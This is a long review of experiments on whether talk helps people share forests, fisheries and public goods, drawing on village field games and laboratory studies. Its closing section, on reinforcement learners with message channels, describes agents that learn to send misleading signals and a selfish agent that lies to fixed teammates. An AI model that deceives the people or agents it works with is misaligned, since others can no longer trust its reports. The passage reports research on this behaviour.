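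The Namibian results are consistent with this. Villagers who had discussed the game gave more, but their expectations of what others would give were no higher than those of villagers in the other conditions. Hoenow and Pourviseh infer that people felt personally obliged to do what they had said, but the researchers did not record the conversations, so they could not check who had promised what. Talk did make expectations more accurate. After discussing the game, 56 percent of villagers guessed their group's average correctly, compared with 33 percent of those who had not talked.

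Later experiments show that Vanberg's result does not rule out guilt. In *Promises and Expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) varied how much the recipient could count on a promise without changing the promise. People were more likely to keep promises when the recipient had higher expectations. People seem to care about expectations they created by making a promise, but few seem to feel responsible for expectations a stranger created.

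Another experiment suggests that promises may not change behaviour at all. As He and colleagues report, Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters had people write promises in a trust game and then delivered only some of them. People tended to keep even the promises they knew had never arrived, which guilt aversion does not predict. But people who could exchange only irrelevant messages were about equally trustworthy. Ismayilov and Potters concluded that trustworthy people are more likely to make promises, not that promises make people trustworthy. The Amsterdam results suggest that promises do change behaviour, since cooperation was much higher when students were free to make them. The results may differ because both students in the Amsterdam game had to decide without knowing the other's choice, so each could gain confidence from the other's promise.

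### When the talk stops

Another way to compare the explanations is to let a group talk and then stop it from talking. In their experiments with chat and a grid of regrowing tokens, Janssen and colleagues reasoned that people would not forget how the game works or stop feeling part of a group as soon as the chat closed. Harvests should then stay high if understanding and identity explain the whole effect, but fall if people need to keep renewing their commitments and reminding each other of the rules.

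Earnings fell significantly when groups that had started with chat lost it. However, groups that had been able to chat before each harvest and see the whole grid still collected an estimated 129 tokens more per period than groups in their first silent periods. There were only four such groups, but the result suggests that part of chat's effect lasts and part needs renewing. The test can't identify precisely which part fades. People also remember who seemed trustworthy, and that impression could last until somebody's behaviour contradicts it.

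When participants had to chat during the harvest, the best groups often combined commitments with statements about what everyone should do. Groups that did badly often used their messages to explain the game. These groups may have been more confused to begin with, so this does not show that explanations are unhelpful.

Together, the experiments make it unlikely that understanding, group identity or fear of reproach alone explains the whole effect of talk. Promises and type recognition have stronger support, but they depend on each other. Promises are credible only if enough people feel bound by them, and many people will keep their promises only if they expect others to do the same. In his review of the field, Pavitt (2018) similarly describes talk as working together with group identity, trust, and norms of reciprocity and fairness. Reproach can also contribute when a group meets repeatedly,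 since it often brought people back to their agreements in the Indiana experiments.

The case against the idea that talk works by improving people's understanding of the problem is weakest for problems like those fishers face, because most of these experiments did not require people to work out a safe total harvest before agreeing to it.

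## Field experiments with people who depend on a shared resource

Since the late 1990s, researchers have run common-pool resource games in villages in Colombia, India and elsewhere to test whether communication works as well among people who depend on a shared forest or fishery for their living as it does among students in experiments.

Villagers recognize the problem, play with their neighbours and can earn about a day's wage. They also bring habits, loyalties and opinions about government rules that students don't have. This makes the results more relevant but harder to interpret, because a villager's choice may be a response to the game, to the real forest or to the neighbour sitting beside them.

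Much about these experiments remains artificial. Participants don't cut down real trees, and a printed table often shows them exactly what each choice will earn. In *Dynamics of Rules and Resources*, Cardenas, Janssen and Bousquet also point out that most of these experiments use a static game, although real resources have ecological features that could be built into it.

### Firewood and water in Colombia

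In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999) studied 112 people from three rural areas of Colombia. In Encino, residents take firewood from cloud forests and drink nearly untreated river water, whose quality declines as the forest shrinks. In the Quindío coffee region, the participants came from families who process forest fibres and face a milder version of the same problem. In Nuquí, on the Pacific coast, people cut mangroves that shelter the fish they eat.

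The participants played in groups of eight. In each round, everyone privately chose to spend between zero and eight months of the year collecting firewood and earned a wage for the remaining time. Collecting firewood paid better than the wage, but the group's total collecting time lowered water quality for everyone. The group earned the most if everyone collected for one month, which paid each person 645 pesos per round. At the Nash equilibrium, everyone collected for six months and earned 155 pesos. If seven people collected for one month and the eighth for eight, that person earned 891 pesos and the others 583 each. The resource recovered fully between rounds, as in the Indiana game.

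All 14 groups began with 8 to 11 silent rounds. Nine groups could then talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five still could not talk, but faced a quota of one month. After each round, the experimenters rolled a die and, if the number was even, inspected one of the eight participants at random. Each person therefore had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected, and anyone caught paid 100 pesos for every month above the quota. The expected fine for an extra month was only 6.25 pesos, enough to lower the Nash equilibrium from six months to five. Cardenas and colleagues kept enforcement weak because they believed real regulations in such villages are rarely enforced well.

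| | Nine groups that could talk | Five groups with a quota |
|---|---|---|
| Months per person, silent rounds | 4.39 | 4.32 |
| Months, first three rounds after the change | 3.70 | 2.60 |
| Months, last three rounds | 3.54 | 4.13 |
| Months, all rounds after the change | 3.53 | 3.40 |
| Pesos per person and round, silent rounds | 370 | 377 |
| Pesos, last three rounds | 470 | 366 |
| Pesos, all rounds after the change | 471 | 449 |

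*Average results from Cardenas and colleagues. Earnings are after fines.*

Talking led the villagers to collect less, moving them about a quarter of the way to the group optimum, and the improvement lasted. The effect was modest compared with that in the Indiana groups with 10 tokens each, which earned nearly the maximum once they could talk. The villagers had a lot to work out in three minutes, since nobody told the groups that could talk what the best total was.

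In the first round under the quota, people collected for less than two months on average, but they soon returned to about four. Over all nine rounds, the regulated groups collected slightly less than the groups that talked and earned almost as much. The case against the regulation therefore depends on comparing the last rounds with the first.

### Did the quota make people more selfish?

Cardenas and colleagues measured each person's concern for others by how far their choice fell below the number of months that would earn them the most, given what the other seven chose. For example, if the others collect for two months each, the eighth person earns the most, 776 pesos, by collecting for eight months. Someone who collects for three months instead, five fewer, earns 652 pesos but raises the earnings of each of the others from 535 to 606.

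In the silent rounds, people chose about 3.2 months less than their best reply. Talk increased this gap to 4.3 months. In the regulated groups, the gap fell from 3.5 months in the last three silent rounds to 1.7 in the last three rounds under the quota. One of the five groups behaved very differently, becoming more restrained. In the other four, the gap was only 0.4 months, which is not statistically different from zero. Cardenas and colleagues concluded that the regulation had crowded out people's concern for the group. On this view, people who had been holding back voluntarily began to weigh the likelihood and size of a fine instead.

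The measure exaggerates this change. Across the five groups, people collected for an average of 4.13 months in the last three rounds under the quota, the same as in the last three silent rounds. The gap shrank because the risk of a fine lowered the most profitable choice from an average of about 7.7 months to 5.8. People who were as considerate as before but ignored the 1 in 16 chance of an inspection would have produced the same result.

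The original gap is also ambiguous. A person who picks a number from zero to eight at random will choose four on average, close to what the villagers chose when they could not talk. Some of their apparent concern for others may have been confusion about a table with 57 rows, or a preference for middle numbers.

Many people may also have obeyed at first and then learned that enforcement was weak. *Effectiveness of Communication and Regulation in Local Commons*, which also reports experiments in rural Colombia, found that the gains from regulation faded to the level seen without communication. That would make the quota ineffective in the long run but not harmful.

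However, this can't fully explain the four groups with the smallest gap. Their average earnings fell from 373 pesos in the last silent rounds to 296 in the last regulated ones. Fines would account for only about a third of that loss on average, so these people must have spent more time collecting firewood than before, apparently about half a month more each. Learning that a rule is weak gives people a reason to return to their old behaviour, but not to collect more than they did before the rule.

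Disappointment with others might explain the rest. Cárdenas and Ostrom (2004), in *What do people bring into the game?*, analysed the same experiments, with one additional group that could talk. People who had just paid a fine did not behave differently in the next round, but they held back more when the rest of the group cut its collecting and less when the group increased it. Cárdenas and Ostrom think the regulation set off a spiral of retaliation against those who took too much.

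Their figures support the claim that people retaliated, but not that regulation made them more inclined to. When the others reduced their collecting by an average of one month, a person's own restraint increased by 0.37 months under the quota and by 0.39 months in the silent rounds before it. More likely, the quota gave people more to react to. Nearly everyone held back at once, and when the announced totals then began to rise, those still complying could see that others had stopped.

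The experiment can't show how much each process contributed. Only five groups faced the quota, and no comparison groups continued in silence, although behaviour in the silent rounds had been fairly stable. The regulated groups also couldn't discuss the rule or scold one another when the total rose, unlike the Indiana groups that could talk.

### Talk combined with a quota

Villagers don't stop talking to each other when the government introduces a quota. In *Centralized and Decentralized Management of Local Common Pool Resources*, Velez, Murphy and Stranlund (2006) therefore tested communication and a quota together, with 300 people in three Colombian fishing regions. In groups of five, each person chose a harvest from zero to eight units. The group did best if everyone harvested one unit, but the Nash equilibrium was six each. After ten rounds without communication, the groups played ten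 more with communication, a quota of one unit, or both.

Each person had a 10 percent chance of an inspection. The low fine was 27 pesos per unit above the quota, too little to change the Nash equilibrium. The medium fine was 165 pesos, which lowered the equilibrium to five units.

| Region | Talk | Quota, low fine | Talk and low fine | Quota, medium fine | Talk and medium fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
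| Caribbean coast | −1.82 | −0.69 | −3.28 | −1.61 | −1.17 |
| Magdalena River | −2.28 | −1.88 | −1.54 | −2.12 | −2.63 |
| Pacific coast | −0.98 | −3.47 | −2.81 | −2.05 | −2.83 |

*Estimated change in units harvested per person, compared with an average of 4.84 in silence, from Velez and colleagues.*

People in the three regions behaved similarly when they could not communicate, but responded differently to the new rules. Even the low fine reduced harvests everywhere, although in theory it should have had no effect. Velez and colleagues suggest that the quota itself helped by showing people what an efficient harvest was.

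They consider a regulation worthwhile only if it improves on talk alone, since fishers will talk anyway. By that standard, adding a quota helped in three of the six combinations and made no clear difference in one. In the other two, the low fine on the Magdalena and the medium fine in the Caribbean, groups with a quota harvested more than groups that only talked, though the evidence for the Caribbean is weaker. Crowding out can therefore happen even when people can discuss the rule, but regulation does not generally cause it.

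The regional differences may reflect people's experience with authorities. On the Pacific coast, where the national fisheries agency is relatively active and fishers generally accept the need for rules, talk had its smallest effect, and both quotas worked better than talk alone. On the Magdalena, participants described regulators as distant, but a local fishermen's association had been making and enforcing its own rules. Talk was very effective there, and neither quota clearly improved on it. The Caribbean participants had little of either kind of organization, and their results don't fit the pattern neatly.

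Three regions are too few to confirm this explanation, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. Each figure in the table comes from only four groups, and because members of a group react to one another, one or two unusual groups could produce a large regional difference. The figures are also averages over ten rounds, so they could hide a decline like the one Cardenas and colleagues found. The regulation in the firewood game looks successful by this measure because it lowered the overall average from 4.32 to 3.40 months.

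The regional results are nevertheless hard to reconcile with classical game theory. As Cardenas, Ahn and Ostrom (2004) explain in *Communication and Co-operation in a Common-Pool Resource Dilemma*, the theory applies the same model of rationality to every player. Such players would have responded to the low fine in the same way on every coast.

In *Can Co-Management Improve the Governance of a Common-Pool Resource?*, Moreno Sánchez and Maldonado (2009) studied fishers near a marine protected area in the Colombian Caribbean. Groups reduced their harvests the most when they could talk and an authority intervened without coercion. If fines undermine agreements, advice from officials may be a safer addition to talk than weak enforcement.

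### Where talk added little

In *Cultural norms, cooperation, and communication*, Ghate, Ghate and Ostrom (2013) describe a game they ran in eight mostly indigenous villages in the Indian state of Maharashtra. Five men from each village shared a forest of 100 paper trees on a board. In each round, each man could privately take up to five trees. A tree was worth 10 rupees, and a day's farm work paid about 40. The remaining trees then increased by 10 percent, up to a limit of 100. From a full board, the group could take a total of nine trees per round and the forest would still grow back to 100.

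If everyone took as much as possible, the forest would be gone after five rounds and the group would have 115 trees. If the group took nine trees in every round, it would have 90 trees after ten rounds and the forest would still be full. The largest possible harvest was 165 trees, which required the group to hold back for the first five rounds and then cut everything by the tenth.

The groups harvested far less than any of these amounts. Before they could talk, they took an average of 70 trees in ten rounds, and in five of the eight villages the forest was full at the start of every round. The forest was not in danger, so talking could do little to protect it. When the same men played again and could talk before each round, they took 58 trees, a difference that was not statistically significant.

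The main change was more equal harvests. In the village of Talwada, where two men had taken 75 of the group's 125 trees, the total harvest fell to 63. In Bijrigavhan, where the men had taken 29 trees, the total rose to 70. The spread of individual harvests, measured by the standard deviation, fell by more than half. Ghate and colleagues also show that the 12 heaviest harvesters cut back while the 12 lightest took more. Some of that would have happened without talk, because people with extreme results in one game tend to be closer to the average in the next. But that tendency would not reduce the overall spread, so the equalizing effect of talk is probably real, unless the men became more alike with practice. In Hoenow and Pourviseh's experiment in Namibia, talk also made contributions more similar within groups.

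Ghate and colleagues attribute the restraint to long-standing norms about forests. Some players were evidently not just trying to earn money. Four men who took almost no trees in the silent game made a sign of respect in front of the harvest box and walked away. Before the second game in one village, an older leader scolded the youngest player, a science graduate, for taking nothing and called educated young people lazy. The graduate answered by explaining carbon storage and rainfall.

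Fear of reproach may also have held the men back, even when they could not speak. They made their choices in private, but Ghate and colleagues paid them openly to imitate village life, where people know who is cutting wood. Neighbours could therefore see who had taken a lot. The study did not compare these villages with others that lacked a strong tradition of forest protection, so it can't show how much of the restraint came from that tradition.

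Talking reduced the average income of a group of villagers from 700 to about 580 rupees, when up to 1,650 was possible. That would be a failure in the Indiana game, but taking less than the sustainable amount may be sensible in a real forest that people want to pass on to their children, particularly if nobody knows exactly how fast the trees grow.

In Cambodia and Vietnam, people were already fairly cooperative before they talked. Werthmann, Weingart and Kirk (2010), in *Common-Pool Resources*, asked groups of four villagers to contribute to a dike in a public goods game with payoffs much like those in Namibia. Participants gave an average of 7.93 out of 10 tokens across all rounds, with and without talk. Talk still significantly increased giving. When a randomly chosen leader later announced a contribution after each discussion, the average changed less, but people gave more similar amounts.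 Giving to a dike was familiar to these villagers, who often contribute money and labour to roads, schools and religious ceremonies.

These cases suggest different reasons why talk may add little. In India, people already took less than the forest could sustain. In Namibia, talk made little difference among friends and relatives, who already gave more than others even without talking. On Colombia's Pacific coast, people still took far more than the group optimum after talking, but they responded well to a quota. Talk can therefore help most where people overuse a resource but are willing to make an agreement among themselves.

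### From the game to the forest

Game results would be most useful if people who show restraint in a game also showed it in the forest. Ghate and colleagues wanted to compare the two but could not, because the government controlled the forests around all eight villages. A badly degraded forest might reflect past logging by contractors more than the behavior of the people who live beside it.

Cárdenas and Ostrom compared choices in the firewood game with what people reported about their lives. In the silent rounds, hardly any of the survey answers helped predict behaviour. The answers predicted behaviour better once people could talk or faced a quota. In the groups that could talk, participants who thought that a state organization should manage the local commons held back about 1.2 months less than others. Under the quota they seem to have held back slightly more, though this result is statistically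 weak. People who belonged to more community organizations showed less restraint under the quota. This resembles the contrast between the Pacific coast and the Magdalena, where people also seemed to respond best to the kind of authority they knew. But only 40 people faced the quota in the firewood game, so these patterns could easily change in a larger sample. Differences in wealth also mattered.

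Cárdenas and Ostrom mention an earlier analysis of some of these data in which the time people spent extracting real forest products helped explain how much they cooperated in the game. This shows that experience carries over into the game, but not that behavior in the game predicts how much wood someone will cut.

*A Field Study on Cooperativeness and Impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons* (2011), by Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt, provides more direct evidence from fishers who live mainly from a shared fishing ground. Those who cooperated more in a public goods game exploited the real fishing ground less, and so did those who were more willing to wait for a larger payment. Patience did not predict contributions in the game, which makes sense because contributing had no effect on later earnings. A one-round game can therefore help predict how heavily a person fishes without measuring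 their patience, which also matters when the stock regrows.

In a second game, Werthmann and colleagues had villagers take fish from a shared pond, where the group earned the most if nobody took any. Without monitoring, participants took an average of 1.94 units each in Vietnam and 5.7 in Cambodia. With a one in six chance of inspection and a fine of four units for every unit taken, the Vietnamese average fell to 0.37. On average, this fine cost more than a person gained by taking fish, so it was a much stronger deterrent than the one in the firewood game.

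The participants came from two Vietnamese villages that had spent a year raising fish together in flooded rice fields. One village had already abandoned the project after the first harvest. Its members complained of poaching, low profits, and neighbours who did not do their share of the work. The fields were large and remote, so people could take fish unnoticed, and some poachers were from outside the group. In the game, only group members could take fish, and everyone learned the exact total after each round.

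The studies that compare games with real life mostly test whether individuals who cooperate in one also cooperate in the other. They don't test whether a village that harvests less after talking in a game would also cut less wood after a village meeting. To find out, researchers would have to arrange such meetings in some villages but not others, and then compare the condition of their forests.

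## Unequal users, larger groups and uncertain limits

In the Indiana game and the Colombian firewood game, everyone in a group had the same endowment and payoffs, so equal shares were the obvious way to divide whatever total the group agreed on. Real users own different boats, hold different rights and live at different points along a canal. They may all accept that the total harvest has to fall and still disagree about who should cut back.

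### Dividing a total among unequal users

Suppose four users of the Indiana lake have 24 tokens per round and the other four have 8. The group optimum is still 36 tokens, and at that total each lake token earns 9 cents more than the factory wage. Equal shares give everyone 4.5 tokens and a gain of 40.5 cents. Shares in proportion to endowments give a large user 6.75 tokens and 60.75 cents, and a small user 2.25 tokens and 20.25 cents. Without an agreement, everyone would put eight tokens into the lake and gain 16 cents. All eight users do better under either rule, but large users prefer proportional shares and small users prefer equal ones, because each gains about 20 cents more per round under the preferred rule.

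Large users also have arguments for the rule that favours them. Schlager and Blomquist, in *Resolving Common Pool Resource Dilemmas and Heterogeneities Among Resource Users*, point out that people who invested more in harvesting equipment may want quotas to reflect this. Drawing on the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, they add that negotiators need to share what they know to find a better plan, but can gain by hiding it when they bargain over shares. Some users may not want an agreement at all. In Colorado, a farmer whose senior water right is legally protected has little reason to negotiate with neighbours who hold junior rights.

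Hackett, Schlager and Walker (1994), in *The role of communication in resolving commons dilemmas*, tested whether talk can overcome such a conflict. Each group had four large users with 24 tokens each and four small users with 8 each. The experimenters changed the returns so that the group optimum was 56 tokens. At the Nash equilibrium, each large user put in 16 tokens and each small user put in all 8, for a total of 96. The table shows how four possible rules for dividing 56 tokens would affect each kind of user.

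| Rule | Tokens, large user | Tokens, small user | Gain, large user | Gain, small user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 16 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 7 | 7 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| In proportion to use without an agreement | 9.3 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| In proportion to endowment | 10.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| The same cut for everyone | 11 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

*Gains from the resource, as multiples of what the same user would gain at the Nash equilibrium.*

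The groups played ten rounds in silence and then ten in which they could talk face to face. According to Ostrom (2005), they earned close to the 49 percent of the maximum gain that theory predicts in the silent rounds. Once they could talk, total use fell to near the optimum, and they earned almost as much as groups of equal users had.

When the experimenters assigned the endowments at random, people put in exactly eight tokens in 67 percent of decisions. Small users had only eight tokens, so the large users did most of the cutting back. If everyone had followed this simple, equal rule, the group would have put in 64 tokens and earned 98 percent of the maximum. In another version, people bid for the large endowments in an auction before play. Their choices were more spread out, mostly between six and ten tokens, perhaps because those who had paid for a large endowment felt entitled to use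 more of it.

With a quota of eight tokens, only large users could break the agreement, and one who put in all 24 tokens while the others complied would have doubled their own gain. The large users therefore gave up the most and had the strongest temptation to cheat. Total use still stayed near the optimum, which is good evidence that talk can work among unequal users, although Buckley and colleagues list only four groups with random assignment.

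Groups may also agree on a rule that is fair but not the most profitable. Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval (2017), in *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance in heterogeneous populations*, studied a public goods game in which players had equal endowments but some benefited more from the common project. Group members could talk periodically and reward one another. Nearly all the unequal groups agreed on how much to give, but most gave up some possible earnings to make incomes more equal. In Hackett's game, by contrast, the equal rule also happened to be almost the most profitable.

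### Upstream users and wealthy neighbours

Farmers at the top of an irrigation canal can take water before those at the bottom. *Coordination and Cooperation in Asymmetric Commons Dilemmas* describes a laboratory game in which people first decide how much to invest in the shared canal and then how much water to take. In *Environmental variability and collective action*, Anderies explains how the two decisions depend on each other. When water is scarce, upstream farmers have a reason to keep it, but downstream farmers who get none have no reason to help maintain the canal.

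When upstream users take too much water, downstream users can respond by withholding their labour, which also reduces the water available upstream. Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas (2011), in *Head-enders as stationary bandits in asymmetric commons*, compared irrigation experiments in the laboratory and in the field. In both, upstream players took more than an equal share. Downstream players revolted if the upstream share was much larger than their own, so groups did well only if upstream players restrained themselves. The term "stationary bandit" comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it for a ruler who robs the same people year after year and so leaves them enough to keep producing.

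An unequal agreement about water may therefore last, provided that downstream farmers still gain from working on the canal. If a downstream farmer's work costs the equivalent of 10 dollars and an equal share of the water is worth 15, the farmer still gains as long as upstream farmers take less than 5 dollars' worth of that share. Downstream farmers may well rebel sooner, because they resent unfair treatment as well as financial loss.

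Differences that do not affect payoffs can also make talk less effective. The Colombian villagers in the firewood game all had the same payoff table, so game theory does not predict that their wealth outside the game would affect cooperation. But in *Real wealth and experimental cooperation*, Cardenas found that groups cooperated less after talking if their members were wealthier or more unequal in wealth. In *Wealth inequality and overexploitation of the commons*, he proposes that differences in wealth limit trust and reciprocity.

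Olson argued that inequality can help a group, because a user with a large stake may find it worthwhile to protect the resource even if others do nothing. The game could not test this, because every villager had the same stake in it. The results suggest that social distance can hinder agreement, but they do not refute Olson. They also come from only ten groups. Ostrom reports that groups used their discussions better when most members were familiar with shared resources such as mangroves than when most lived mainly from their own property. Wealthier villagers may therefore have cooperated less because they had less experience of sharing a resource, not because their neighbours distrusted them.

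### More users on the same lake

Larger groups gain more from an agreement, relative to what their members would otherwise earn, but have more difficulty keeping it. On the Indiana lake, with 25 tokens each, four selfish users would earn 64 percent of the maximum gain without an agreement, while twelve would earn only 28 percent. If twelve users agree on the optimum, each gains about 3.5 times as much as without an agreement. But if one user then breaks the agreement in the most profitable way, that user's gain is multiplied by about 3.5 again. With four users, both factors are only about 1.6.

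The greater benefit of agreement may help explain why Balliet's meta-analysis found that communication had a larger effect in larger groups. The later meta-analysis by Jin and colleagues found that group size affected cooperation inconsistently. These results are compatible, because cooperation can be equally high in large and small groups even if communication makes more difference in the large ones.

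The design of public goods games may also explain some of the inconsistency. In the Brown University game, each dollar given paid 40 cents to each of four members, or 1.60 dollars in total. If the experimenter expands the group to twelve and still pays each member 40 cents, a dollar given is worth 4.80 dollars to the group. If the experimenter keeps the total at 1.60 dollars, the giver gets back only 13 cents. Adding players can therefore make giving more attractive or less attractive, depending on what the experimenter holds constant.

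Few experiments compare group sizes in common-pool resource games that allow communication. In the game that Buckley and colleagues examined, twelve people using text chat did about as well as the eight Indiana participants who had 25 tokens each and talked face to face, but worse than the Indiana groups whose members had 10 tokens each. The games also differed in endowments and communication medium, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of group size alone.

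Larger groups may also fail to reach an agreement at all. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) studied whether players in a public goods game would set up binding institutions, such as sanctions or enforced commitments to cooperate. Earlier experiments had found that small groups benefit from being able to do this. When the group size increased from four to eight or twelve, players almost never set up such institutions. Individuals were less willing to be bound, and those who were willing had trouble reaching a unanimous decision.

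Unanimity is harder to reach in a larger group even if each person is just as willing to agree. If each person independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting a proposal, everyone accepts it 66 percent of the time in a group of four, 43 percent in a group of eight and 28 percent in a group of twelve. This decline is too gradual to explain why institutions almost never form, so the drop in individual willingness must have contributed too.

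The eight-person Indiana groups often reached non-binding agreements. When members had 25 tokens each and could talk before every round, they had an agreement in 95 percent of rounds. Four of the six groups that could choose their own fines adopted them, and Ostrom says a majority vote was enough. Detemple and Kosfeld's result is therefore better evidence about binding rules that need everyone's consent than about talk in general. A person with doubts about an unenforced quota can try it for a round and abandon it later, which a binding commitment would not allow.

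### When some users miss the meeting

The more users a resource has, the less likely it is that all of them will take part in the discussion. Schmitt, Swope and Walker (2000) studied this in *Collective Action with Incomplete Commitment*, using the 25-token Indiana game. Six people could talk before each round, but two other users could not join them. In one version, a computer chose the outsiders' contributions at random, from 4 to 12 tokens. In the others, the outsiders were people, either limited to the same range or free to put in as much as they liked.

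| Who could talk | Rounds with an agreement | Decisions that broke it | Average breach, in tokens | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight users | 95% | 13% | 3.3 | 73% |
| Six; computer chose for the other two | 64% | 15% | 2.8 | 69% |
| Six; two people limited to 4–12 tokens | 98% | 16% | 2.5 | 80% |
| Six; two people without that limit | 31% | 50% | 7.8 | 6% |

*Results from Schmitt and colleagues, who took the first row from the earlier Indiana experiments.*

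The computerized outsiders seem to have made agreements harder to reach but hardly any harder to keep, since the agreement rate fell from 95 to 64 percent while the breach rate barely changed. When the outsiders were people without the tighter limit, groups had trouble both reaching agreements and keeping them.

The payoffs show why insiders had so little to gain from an agreement in that version. If the six insiders keep to 4.5 tokens each, two selfish outsiders do best by putting in 15 tokens each. Each insider then gains about 17 cents, only one cent more than without any agreement, while each outsider gains 56 cents. If the outsiders can put in no more than 12 tokens each, each insider gains nearly 24 cents. Even an agreement that nobody breaks may therefore be hardly worth making if outsiders can take most of what it saves.

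Participants saw only the group's total, so an insider who took too much could also let the outsiders take the blame. In a real fishery, a village might benefit more from persuading an authority to limit visiting boats than from holding another meeting among its own fishers. Each version with outsiders involved only three to five groups, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Limits that nobody knows exactly

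A known danger point can make an agreement easier to keep. Suppose eight fishers must leave a total of 100 tonnes in a lake, or the fishery will collapse and each will lose the equivalent of 30 tonnes. They agree to leave 12.5 tonnes each. A fisher who takes back one tonne gains that tonne but loses 30. Keeping the agreement is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which makes the promise self-committing, unlike in the ordinary Indiana game.

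Now suppose the amount they need to leave is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 tonnes. Within that range, each extra tonne left in the water raises the lake's chance of survival by one percentage point, which is worth 0.3 tonnes to the fisher who leaves it and 2.4 tonnes to the group. The group would do best to leave 150 tonnes, but a selfish fisher would leave nothing. If the range is only 90 to 110 tonnes, each extra tonne within it raises the chance of survival by five points and is worth 1.5 tonnes to the fisher, so an agreement to leave 110 tonnes can hold.

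*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which groups of ten contributed chips to avoid a simulated disaster. Players first exchanged non-binding proposals for the group's total and pledges for their own contributions. When they knew that the group needed 150 chips, most groups avoided the disaster. Uncertainty about how much the disaster would cost made little difference. But when the number needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, cooperation collapsed. Players could still propose an ambitious total, but they did not contribute enough to reach it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that this is why countries agree on climate goals and then do too little to meet them. In a 2014 experiment, they found that groups often avoided the disaster if the range was narrow enough.

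Even when a group knows its target, it must still decide who pays. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) gave six players 40 euros each and ten rounds in which to contribute a total of 120. If they failed, everyone had a 50 percent chance of losing whatever they had left. In the unequal version, the computer contributed a total of 12 euros from each of three players over the first three rounds and nothing from the other three. The group then needed another 84 euros, or 14 each if they shared the cost equally. Equal payments gave the poorer players no financial reason to help meet the target, because they would have 14 euros left, the same as they could expect on average if they paid nothing and the group failed. The richer players would have 26 instead of an expected 20.

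Without communication, five of ten equal groups and two of ten unequal groups reached the target. When players could twice announce how much they intended to contribute, seven equal groups and six unequal groups did. Unequal groups tended to succeed when the richer players committed early to paying more. These numerical pledges seem to have been more useful than the announcements at Brown University, possibly because a known target gives people a reason to coordinate. But with only ten groups in each version, the size of the pledges' benefit is very uncertain.

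These are contribution games, in which people give up money to prevent a loss. The logic of a known or unknown limit also applies to a fishery, where a fisher who leaves fish in the water gives up income to protect everyone, but the results may not carry over. One fisher can catch the fish that another leaves behind, a temptation that a common fund doesn't create. Fishers can also watch their catches and revise a quota before the stock collapses, while Barrett and Dannenberg's players contributed only once and, when the threshold was uncertain, learned what it was only afterwards. In addition, none of the groups could talk freely.

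Experiments by Ramzi Suleiman, Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu more closely resemble the use of a shared resource. People privately requested amounts from a pool of uncertain size, and nobody received anything if the requests added up to more than the pool held. People requested more when the range of possible sizes was wider. Uncertainty can therefore lead people to take more from a resource as well as to contribute less.

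But better information alone is not enough. Ostrom describes a common-pool resource experiment in which Moir (1995) told participants exactly which joint strategy would earn the group the most. This affected how much they took only in the next round. The resource in the game could not collapse, so people who knew the best total could still gain by taking more than their share of it.

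## Reinforcement learners with message channels

Reinforcement learners with a message channel start with meaningless symbols and have to learn to communicate with them, unlike the people in the experiments described so far, who could say "five tokens each" and be understood. Experiments since 2018 suggest that this is difficult even for agents that share a reward, and much more difficult for agents whose interests conflict.

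### How symbols acquire a meaning

A reinforcement learner has a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. When an action earns more reward than expected, training makes that action more likely in similar situations. An agent with a message channel also has a policy for choosing which symbol to send, and training adjusts it in the same way. The other agents observe the symbol before they next act.

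Suppose a school of fish is equally likely to be in the left or right bay of a lake. One agent, the sender, can see where the fish are and sends symbol A or B. The other, the receiver, sees only the symbol and chooses a bay. Both earn 1 if the receiver finds the fish. At first the sender picks symbols at random, but by chance it may come to send A 55 percent of the time when the fish are on the left, and B 55 percent of the time when they are on the right. A receiver that goes left after A and right after B then finds the fish 55 percent of the time instead of 50. Training strengthens the receiver's habit, so the sender earns more by using the symbols consistently, and that consistency makes the symbols more useful to the receiver. The pair could equally well have learned to use A for right and B for left.

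This process can easily fail to start. If the fish are in the left bay 70 percent of the time, a receiver that always goes left finds them 70 percent of the time. Following the messages is no better until the sender uses the right symbol in more than 70 percent of cases. Before that, the receiver does best to ignore the messages, so the sender gets the same reward whatever it sends. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem. Designers often give agents a small bonus for behaving randomly, so that they explore more options. The paper points out that this makes the problem worse, because it pushes the sender back towards meaningless messages.

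Some designers avoid the problem by connecting the agents' networks during training. The receiver's errors then pass back through the message into the sender's network, showing how a different message would have helped. Eccles and colleagues object that this effectively turns several agents into one. If the agents were fishers with separate interests, it would in effect train the sender to serve the receiver.

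Agents can coordinate well without sharing a language. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), pairs of agents learned to earn high rewards, but on average they interpreted the signals differently about half the time. Each agent had adapted to its partner's habits, and pairs with mismatched interpretations could not coordinate with new partners. A group's record of successful coordination therefore would not be enough to show that newcomers will understand its agreements.

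### When the sender gains by misleading

Now suppose the two agents compete for the fish, so the sender earns 1 when the receiver goes to the wrong bay. If the receiver has learned that A means left, the sender earns more by sending A when the fish are on the right, and training makes it do so more often. The receiver then finds the fish less often than it would by guessing, so training weakens its response to the symbols. It may start doing the opposite of what they suggest, but then the sender gains by switching back. The agents reach the babbling equilibrium once the receiver ignores the symbols, because every message then earns the sender the same reward and training no longer favors any of them.

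A selfish agent can keep misleading others if they do not adapt. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers trained a cooperative team, replaced one member with a selfish agent, and kept the other members' policies fixed while the newcomer learned. They expected the newcomer to lie about its observations when the agents competed for limited rewards. Babbling protects receivers from this exploitation only if they keep learning.

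In the single-season prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent does best by overfishing even when others keep their promises to harvest less, so training also does not reward it for heeding those promises. Agents are more likely to learn to use messages about where the resource is plentiful, because these may benefit all of them.

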